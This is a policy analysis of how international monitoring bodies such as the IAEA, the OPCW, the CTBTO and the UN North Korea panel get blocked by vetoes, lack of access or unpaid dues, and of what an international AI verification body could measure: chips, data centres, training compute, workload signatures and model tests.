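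Iran, Russia and China don't accept this. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own promises under the deal and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. In a joint statement in June 2026, they called the attempted snapback "null and void" and said the Council's resolution on the deal had expired on 18 October 2025 (Russia, 2026).

Both sides know how much uranium Iran enriched before the strikes, but they disagree about who had the right to respond, which a better measurement could not settle. France may therefore consider a company that trades with Iran to be violating UN sanctions while China does not, and this weakens the sanctions even if every European government enforces them.

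### War in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Khamenei and other senior leaders, and the fighting later damaged nuclear facilities. In Li (2026), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song Under the Agenda Item 5(d)*, China objected that the attack came during negotiations.

Gabbard told Congress in March that only the president could decide whether Iran had posed an "imminent threat", according to ABC News (2026). On that view, intelligence agencies could report what Iran had and what it was doing, but only a politician could make the judgement that justified a war. An international body would have even less say in that judgement than the agencies did.

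After three months of war, the IAEA's next report made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's programme, according to The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran nuclear programme*. Inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites, so this isn't good evidence that the war had little effect.

In June, the month the United States and Iran reached an interim peace deal, Netanyahu said that Iran would already have had nuclear weapons, and would have used them, if Israel had not acted. The Associated Press's *Netanyahu's claims about Iran's nuclear program run counter to public evidence* (2026) found no public evidence for this. Nobody can test the claim now, because the wars changed what Iran could do.

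By September the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again. In the week the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran attacked American targets in Jordan, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The 9 September resolution got four more votes than the June 2025 finding of non-compliance. This doesn't necessarily mean that four governments had changed their minds, because some of the Board's seats had passed to other countries.

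### The position in November 2026

In November Iran told the IAEA that it couldn't discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran said it would fully resume safeguards once conditions allowed, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

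Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November. They said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Russia and China had made a similar argument in their joint statement with Iran in June, which said the attacks had made normal safeguards impossible and asked for guarantees against further attacks.

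The great powers agree that Iran is keeping inspectors away from its uranium, but they disagree about what that implies. A state with a secret bomb programme would do this, but so might a state without one if it feared that its enemies would learn where the uranium was and bomb it. Iran's refusal is therefore only weak evidence that it is building a weapon, although its safeguards agreement still requires it to let inspectors in.

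By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. In the latest quarter, it inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Its inspectors still don't know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel began bombing.

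## How a state can block or starve a monitoring body

Iran stopped the IAEA from measuring its uranium by keeping inspectors away from it. Other governments have stopped evidence from reaching anyone by ending an investigation's mandate, interrupting its flow of data or not paying their share of its budget.

| Method | Who can use it | How quickly it works | What other states lose |
|---|---|---|---|
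| End the mandate | Any permanent member of the UN Security Council, if the mandate needs renewing | On the day the mandate expires | All future findings |
| Cut the data | The state that hosts the instruments | At once | Readings from that state's territory |
| Refuse access | The state under inspection | At once | Evidence from its sites, some of which may soon disappear |
| Withhold money | The members that pay most | Over months | Field work, as the cash runs out |

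### Three vetoes on Syria

In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW checks compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its inspectors could already establish whether someone had used such weapons in Syria's civil war, and the new team had to identify who had used them. By late 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack.

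The team's mandate lasted a year at a time, and the second year ended on 17 November 2017. On 24 October Russia vetoed a renewal. Eleven Security Council members voted in favour, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

The team was due to report two days later on Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held town where an attack had killed dozens of people in April. Russia wanted the Council to discuss that report before voting, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*. The request was reasonable because the mandate still had three weeks to run.

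The investigators then concluded that the Syrian government, Russia's ally, had released the nerve agent sarin on the town. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* describes how Russia rejected the finding and demanded substantial reform of the process. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town, had taken no samples at the air base the aircraft had allegedly flown from, and could not fully trace who had handled some of the evidence.

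The investigators replied that the town was too dangerous to visit and that they already had enough evidence. Impurities in the sarin matched the Syrian government's stockpile, and the government itself had provided some of the samples. The investigators also disclosed that some hospitals had recorded patients arriving before the attack, but they thought this too minor to outweigh the other evidence.

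On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate by a year. Bolivia put a rival Russian draft to the vote, and the Council rejected it by seven votes to four, with four abstentions (UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*). The Russian draft would have kept the team going but set aside its finding on Khan Sheikhoun until it had investigated again.

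Japan then proposed an extension "to allow for further discussions", according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting on 17 November. Russia vetoed that as well, although it would have lasted only a month (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017)). The team's mandate ended that day. Russia had received the report three weeks earlier. If it mainly wanted better working methods, another month would have given it time to negotiate them.

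Less than five months later, on 7 April 2018, an attack on the town of Douma killed dozens of people. OPCW inspectors could look for traces of chemicals, but no international body had the authority to name the attacker. Within a week the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites based on their own intelligence, a return to what Park's model terms private triggers.

Russia could end the investigation alone because the mandate had an expiry date and Russia could veto its renewal. If the Council had set no date, Russia would have needed nine votes to end the investigation, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that decision. The IAEA and the OPCW are much safer from this kind of veto because their treaties don't expire. But a permanent member might not agree to create an investigation that it couldn't later end.

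### The panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council's expert panel on North Korea, created in 2009 to help monitor sanctions, had the same weakness. Its eight experts, who included nationals of all five permanent Council members, reported twice a year on matters such as illegal coal shipments and stolen cryptocurrency.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's annual renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, according to the Associated Press (2024). The mandate ran out on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

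Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that Western countries were trying to "strangle" North Korea and that sanctions had proved irrelevant to curbing its nuclear programme. Russia complained that the panel "focuses on trivial matters", according to *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024). Russia also wanted the sanctions to come up for regular renewal.

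Malta's ambassador replied that the draft already contained "significant compromises", including a link between the panel's renewal and a broader discussion of sanctions (Permanent Mission of Malta to the UN, *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal of the 1718 Committee Panel*, 2024). The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024).

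If the sanctions haven't worked, as Russia says, that is a reason to change them rather than to end the reports on who is breaking them. The timing also supports the critics. Bottollier-Depois notes that weeks before the veto, the panel had said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia. In the panel's last days, its investigators reported that debris from a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean ballistic missile.

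### The stations that went silent

A state that hosts monitoring stations can block evidence without a vote. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels. The test ban network's seismic and infrasound stations recorded the blast. Other governments also needed radioactive traces to learn what had exploded, and the stations best placed to collect them were in Russia.

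Several of those stations then stopped sending data. The dates come from The Fiji Times and RFE/RL, and the numbers from the treaty's list of stations.

| Station | Number | Stopped sending | Working again by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirov | RN54 | 10 August | Not confirmed |
| Dubna | RN61 | 10 August | Not confirmed |
| Bilibino | RN57 | 13 August | Yes |
| Zalesovo | RN59 | 13 August | Not confirmed |
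| Peleduy | RN56 | Not reported | Yes |

Russian officials told the CTBTO they were having "communication and network issues". The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019). Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, added that sending the data was voluntary. He had a point, since the treaty is not in force. By the end of 2025, only 50 of the 89 states that host facilities had signed an agreement or arrangement with the CTBTO on how to run them.

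Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, posted a simulation in which the plume from the accident reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August. Michael Schöppner, a researcher in Vienna, told the German broadcaster DW that Russia might have switched off the stations in the plume's path.

Arms Control Wonk's *Guest Post* (2019) examined how likely it was that several detectors would fail independently at the same time. If each of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were independently out of action one week in ten, the chance of at least four being out in a given week would be about 0.3%. But a fault in a shared communications link could cut off data from all of them, and Russia gave a similar explanation, so the outages don't prove that it tampered with the stations.

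Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, thought the network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event" (Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019)). Stations elsewhere had recorded the explosion itself, but his point applies less well to the radioactive plume, which according to DW would have travelled almost entirely over Russian territory.

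Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said the accident involved "isotope power sources", which produce energy from radioactive decay. In October 2019 the United States said it had concluded that a nuclear reaction occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile. In 2026 the official who announced this, Thomas DiNanno, would accuse China of nuclear testing. Because the nearest stations sent no data at the crucial time, other governments had less shared evidence for judging between the Russian and American accounts.

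### Delay at the gate

When evidence decays, a state can seriously weaken an investigation by letting inspectors in late. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus within a week of the attack on Douma but did not get to the site until 21 April, two weeks after the attack. Syria and Russia, which controlled the area, blamed security problems. These were real, since a UN team scouting the route had come under fire. By the time the inspectors reached the site, any chlorine gas had long dispersed, so they had to look for its residues in materials such as wood and concrete.

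Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that on-site inspections under the test ban treaty must wait until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more states, so any one of them can prevent inspections everywhere by not ratifying, even in countries that would welcome inspectors.

### Running out of money

In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new head of the OPCW, told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The United States, its largest contributor, had not paid its dues in full. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that Dallafior planned to pause operations in December and that the OPCW might have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria. Operations could cease from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава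 ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States had also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The test ban organisation is also short of money, though less severely. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier. Russia and China had paid in full and the United States only in part, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025).

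By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid their 2026 dues to the CTBTO in full and another 27, including Russia and China, had paid some. The United States was on neither list in the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). It often pays international bodies late in the calendar year because its budget year starts in October, so the August figures may make the problem look worse than it is. But members have also frozen the CTBTO's 2026 budget at the 2025 level, which is a cut after inflation.

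A government can also withhold money only from work it dislikes. In 2002 the Bush administration began withholding about $800,000 a year for preparing on-site inspections because it doubted the inspections would be effective, according to The Washington Times (2007). The amount withheld was only about 3.5% of the American contribution of some $23 million.

IAEA members owed the agency €124.2 million in regular dues, equal to nearly a third of what it had charged them for 2025, according to the EU. The United States and China, which together account for 45% of its budget, have increasingly paid late (The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*). At one point, more than half the members had not paid and the agency had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*.

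The IAEA's staff have proposed a cash reserve of one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports the proposal. If the United States and China paid nothing for a year, everyone else paid in full in January, and the agency spent at an even rate, the other members' money would last until about the middle of July. The reserve would cover one more month.

The penalty for not paying dues is mild and slow to take effect. A member of the IAEA or the OPCW loses its vote only once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. A large contributor can therefore cause a funding crisis well before it loses its vote.

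A government may pay late because of its own budget problems, whatever the inspectors report. But staff who depend on two governments for 45% of their budget still have a reason to avoid offending either. Unlike a veto, a funding cut takes months to have an effect. The government can reverse the cut by paying, but inspectors can't later collect the evidence they missed.

### The OPCW's own investigators

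After Russia's vetoes, Britain and other governments turned to the OPCW's full membership, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The 82 votes in favour were 77% of those cast, above the required two-thirds, but came from fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members.

The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019. These are its first four reports:

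| Published | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks with sarin or chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 (mustard) | Islamic State |

Russia argues that the vote was illegal because only the Security Council can assign blame, and that giving the OPCW this power required amending the treaty. Supporters reply that the treaty already allows members to take measures to ensure compliance, and that the team establishes facts without convicting anyone. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below the standard for a criminal conviction.

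Russia also disputes the evidence, particularly on Douma. In a leaked assessment, an OPCW engineer argued that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand. The team later considered whether someone had staged the attack, commissioned its own analysis, and concluded that a government helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The disagreement within the OPCW gave doubters reason to look closely at the later report, but the team answered the engineer's main point.

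The Syrian government refused to let the team into the country, and the Council did not support it. The team's findings still led the OPCW's members to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office there in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The punishment was mild, but the Council had been unable to agree on any. Fewer states voted against the suspension than had opposed creating the team.

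The team comes fairly close to producing a common signal. It works for an organisation to which Russia, China and Syria all belong, so every member gets the same report from staff it helps to pay for. The finding against Islamic State is only limited evidence of neutrality, because nearly every government was hostile to that group. The team also depends on the OPCW's budget, so it remains vulnerable to unpaid American dues even though the 2018 vote freed it from the Russian veto.

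### Eleven states watching North Korea

After the veto on the North Korea panel, the United States said it would find another way to monitor the sanctions (Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). In October 2024 it launched the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. The team published its first report in May 2025, 13 months after the panel's mandate ended.

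That report was about military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It estimated that North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. It also estimated that Russia had supplied more than a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the UN's annual limit. In October 2025 the team published a second report, on cybercrime, which estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

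North Korea dismissed the team as a political tool of the West, and Russia objects that it bypasses the Security Council. The eleven governments answer that the sanctions still bind every UN member, whether or not the Council has a panel to monitor them.

The team's reports are public signals in the narrow sense that anyone can read them. For the team's members, they serve much the same purpose as the panel's reports, because eleven governments have agreed on one account and each knows that the others accept it. Outsiders have less reason to trust the reports, because every member is an ally or close partner of the United States. A government that suspects the members of publishing only what hurts their rivals will give little weight to claims based on secret intelligence, though it can still check some of the evidence, such as the movements of a named ship.

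The panel's reports were harder to dismiss because Russian and Chinese experts helped write them. Those experts could also weaken or delay the text. Without them, the eleven governments can probably publish stronger accusations than the panel could, but fewer governments will believe them.

The value of such a coalition depends on whether its members are the ones who need to act. China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, so the eleven members can do little about coal or oil without China's cooperation. They can do more about stolen cryptocurrency, because some of the exchanges and companies that handle it operate under their laws and can freeze it.

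## What an AI monitoring body could measure

The UN's panel on North Korea could examine missile debris in Kharkiv and track ships at sea. An AI monitoring body would find less evidence in the open, because companies train models on chips inside guarded buildings.

### Why computation stays in the building

An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in a fraction of a second. Some of that energy travels through the rock into other countries, and no government can prevent this.

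A large training run releases more energy than a small nuclear test, but slowly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of AI hardware, at about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 such chips running for 90 days would use about 370 times as much energy as a 500-tonne nuclear test, roughly the smallest that the CTBTO's network can reliably detect. Nearly all of the training run's energy leaves the building as warm air or water. An outsider may be able to tell that the chips are running, but the heat is much the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

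*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't reliably learn the details of one another's computing, so checks made without the host's cooperation are of limited use. Inspectors also can't count on finding traces later. A particle of enriched uranium can stay on a wall for years, but a chip keeps no comparable record of a finished calculation, so someone has to record the calculation as it happens.

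An AI body would therefore have to work mostly as the IAEA does, by permission of the host. These are the main things it could try to measure:

| Measurement | Does the host have to agree? | How fast it arrives | What every member could see | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and location | Yes, as do the states that make the chips | Weeks or months for a first count, then quickly | Totals for each country | Counting by hand, yes |
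| Data centre construction and power | Not for satellite images | Days | The images themselves | Yes, for large sites |
| Size of a training run | Yes | During the run or soon after | A range of operations | Roughly |
| What a cluster is doing | Yes | Seconds to weeks | Whether it matches the declaration | Mostly not |
| Model test results | Yes | Days or weeks | Scores on agreed tests | Partly |
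| Reports from insiders | Not for whistleblowers | Unpredictably | A conclusion without names | Yes |

### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore record most new AI chips as the chips left a handful of factories. The governments that host the factories would have to agree, but a state that only bought chips couldn't prevent the count. China makes some of its own chips, so its factories would have to admit inspectors too.

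Inspectors could then track the chips in each data centre with the same calculation the IAEA uses for plutonium. Chips are counted in whole numbers, so a well-run data centre should have none unaccounted for.

The main source of error is the opening stock, because nobody has a full list of the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total. Between hundreds of thousands and several million chips have no known owner, and half a million would fill five data centres of 100,000 chips each. The IAEA had a similar problem with undeclared sites in Iraq before 1991.

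*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This would save inspectors a journey but give only a rough position, and today's chips aren't secure enough for a rival to rely on the answer.

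The monitoring body could publish totals for each country and keep addresses and serial numbers confidential.

### Buildings and electricity

Satellite images are the closest equivalent to the seismic network, because they need no consent and every government can see the same images. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. They base this on a test in which a program that classifies satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed only four, all smaller. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

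New images can arrive within days, and a large data centre takes many months to build, so governments would usually have plenty of warning. But a picture of a 100-megawatt building only lets analysts estimate that it could hold about 100,000 chips. It doesn't show whether the chips have arrived or what they are being used for.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, proposes a worldwide AI monitoring network partly inspired by the CTBTO's. It would combine data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing with information volunteered by companies. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would help when a suspected state has a powerful ally, because other governments are often reluctant to accuse such states.

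An automatic trigger would need a very low rate of false alarms, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If the network checked 1,000 of them daily, with one false alarm per thousand checks, it would trigger an average of one needless inspection a day. Much of the data would also come from the host country's own power companies, so its government could easily cut it off, much as data from Russia's radionuclide stations stopped arriving in 2019.

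### How large was the training run?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors have counted 100,000 chips in a data centre, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and everyone accepts that a run lasted 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the inspectors also need to know the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieved. At 40%, the total is:

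100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is slightly over the limit. But if nobody measured the utilisation, governments could reasonably assume other figures:

| Utilisation | Total operations | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 48% below |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 4% above |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 30% above |

A rival could announce a serious breach while the host said it had used only about half its allowance, even if both agreed on the number of chips, their speed and the dates. The dispute over Lop Nur is similar, because the estimated size of the alleged explosion depends on whether China set it off in a cavity.

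A monitoring body could measure power draw, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone limit estimates of total computation only weakly. They also found that repeating some of the declared work narrows those estimates.

Governments could avoid much of the argument by writing a utilisation figure into the agreement. If every run were counted at 40%, whatever its actual utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would reach the limit on the 87th day, and anyone who knew the number of chips and how long they had run could check. The rule would be crude, because an efficient company could do more computing than a wasteful one under the same limit, but each government would know in advance what counted as a breach.

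They would also have to define a training run. If a company trains a model for two months and then spends another month improving it, the agreement has to specify whether that is one run or two. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, counts precise definitions among the main lessons of nuclear verification for AI. The test ban treaty, which never defines a nuclear explosion, is an example of the problems that can arise without them.

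The lower the limit on training, the sooner inspectors need the data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals would allow up to 10²⁷. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the example would pass the lower limit in about seven hours and the higher one in about 290 days. Monthly reports might be fast enough for the higher limit, but they would come too late to stop a breach of the lower one.

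### Why a fixed limit becomes less informative

Governments would limit training operations mainly because they can't directly limit what a model can do. The number of operations becomes a weaker guide to capability over time, as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer of them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues expect this progress to make any fixed limit out of date (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

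Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 9.4 × 10²⁴ in five years. A company that stayed just under a limit of 3 × 10²⁶ could by then train a model that would need about 10²⁸ operations with today's methods. Inspectors might measure the compute used in training perfectly and still learn little about how dangerous the model was. The IAEA has less of this problem because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes much more slowly.

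Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could revise the limit regularly, using tests of what models can do. When a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute, the panel would lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

But a lower limit is harder to check. After five halvings, the equivalent of the 90-day run in the example would need only about 3,100 chips and 3 megawatts, too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared data centres to become unworkable first as limits fall. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites should remain workable for longer.

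### What the chips are doing

An agreement might allow a data centre to run existing models but not to train new ones. Inspectors would have to tell training from running, preferably without seeing the models or customers' data.

A monitoring body could measure chips' power use to help tell whether they are training an AI model. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate, exchange their results and start again about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Power use is less regular when chips are answering customers' questions. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of AI models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models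 that were new to it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) gave software examples of permitted work only and had it flag anything that looked different. The software typically raised the alarm about 3 seconds after a training run began, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is good for a single chip, but 100,000 chips in a data centre would together produce about 11,000 an hour at that rate. Inspectors could probably respond only when many chips raised the alarm at once, as should happen during a large training run.

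A single meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false alarm rate. Each check covered five minutes, so a data centre that never trained anything would cause about three false alarms a day. Some other kinds of work draw power in a similar rhythm to training and could cause more. These results come from simulated power readings, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work in a real data centre.

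Power readings can't show which model a company is running or what data it uses. Inspectors need records of the computing work to find that out. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes attaching devices to the network cables in existing data centres to record the traffic. The operator would keep the recordings on site. Inspectors would get only a short code for each recording, which would no longer match the recording if anyone altered it. They would later pick some recordings at random, and secure computers on the site would repeat the recorded work and report whether the results matched.

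Random checks can work well even if inspectors examine very little of a data centre's work. If 1% of that work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including some of it. Every member could receive the same short answer, such as "all 300 samples matched", without any model or customer data leaving the building.

A mismatch would be harder to interpret. Cankaya points out that it could result from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, and that treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The members would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. The IAEA faces the same problem when a seal breaks or a camera fails.

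Checks like these can cover only the chips inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of linked chips, but does not address undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes the same limitation but argues the checks would still be valuable, because under most plausible agreements the monitored chips would include those in all the largest data centres.

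Inspectors wouldn't have to account for every calculation to rule out a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for such a run. The 100,000 chips in the example provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could confirm 95% of them, the rest would allow about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, far too few to exceed a limit of 3 × 10²⁶. Under a limit of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to confirm about 99.7%.

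### Testing the finished model

A monitoring body could test a model's capabilities instead of counting operations. For instance, it could test whether the model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer has to provide access, and the testing takes days or weeks.

The United States and China have both started on this at home. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release.

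Testing a rival's model is harder. Scher and Thiergart identify three problems: confirming that it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that work. A code calculated from the model's files could show whether the company later released the same model the inspectors tested. Some Nvidia chips can already run a test in a sealed-off part of the hardware, so the testers never see the model and its owner never sees the questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would be secure enough against a determined government.

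Even with better security, the tests could not reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model gives testers a working recipe for a nerve agent, they know it can provide one, but if it doesn't, they may have asked the wrong questions. The body could share the scores with every member, but it would have to keep some questions and answers secret because they would be dangerous in themselves.

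### People who know

A large AI project needs many staff, and some of them would probably know about a breach. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them does. The true figure could be much lower, because people who work together may share loyalties or fear the same punishment.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Two rely on insiders, through whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, and the last is national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance largely on its own, so the system could still work if one failed.

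The layers based on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and familiar, but say it is unclear how well these would work. A whistleblower can come forward without the host's consent, which interviews require. Insiders can be mistaken or have a grudge. To protect whistleblowers, a monitoring body could use their reports mainly to decide where to inspect, as the IAEA did with the American tip about Syria.

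### The IAEA's tools, one by one

People who discuss an "IAEA for AI" usually compare whole institutions. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. It considers how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who might be willing to use it, and how soon it could be ready.

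Krawec discusses three of them in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports from states | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

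The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific papers and social media posts and refreshes twice a day. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Krawec rates this approach highly because independent researchers could build something similar for AI without permission from any government or company.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool in the near future. Tools with higher ratings would tend to provide weaker evidence. A public database can contain only what people have published or leaked. A hardware list that inspectors could check would be much stronger evidence and is technically simple, but Krawec rates it low because no international body has the power to demand one. If governments created such a body, the rating would presumably rise.

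Krawec also recommends comparing information from different sources, as the IAEA does. For example, if a company reported 50,000 chips at a site, inspectors could compare that number with factory records, satellite images and their own count.

### What works today

Harack and colleagues assessed which kinds of AI agreement states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

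| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms might rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also have to cover. The "yes" for data centres is therefore more encouraging than one based on optimistic assumptions, but it still depends on governments paying to develop and install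 new equipment.

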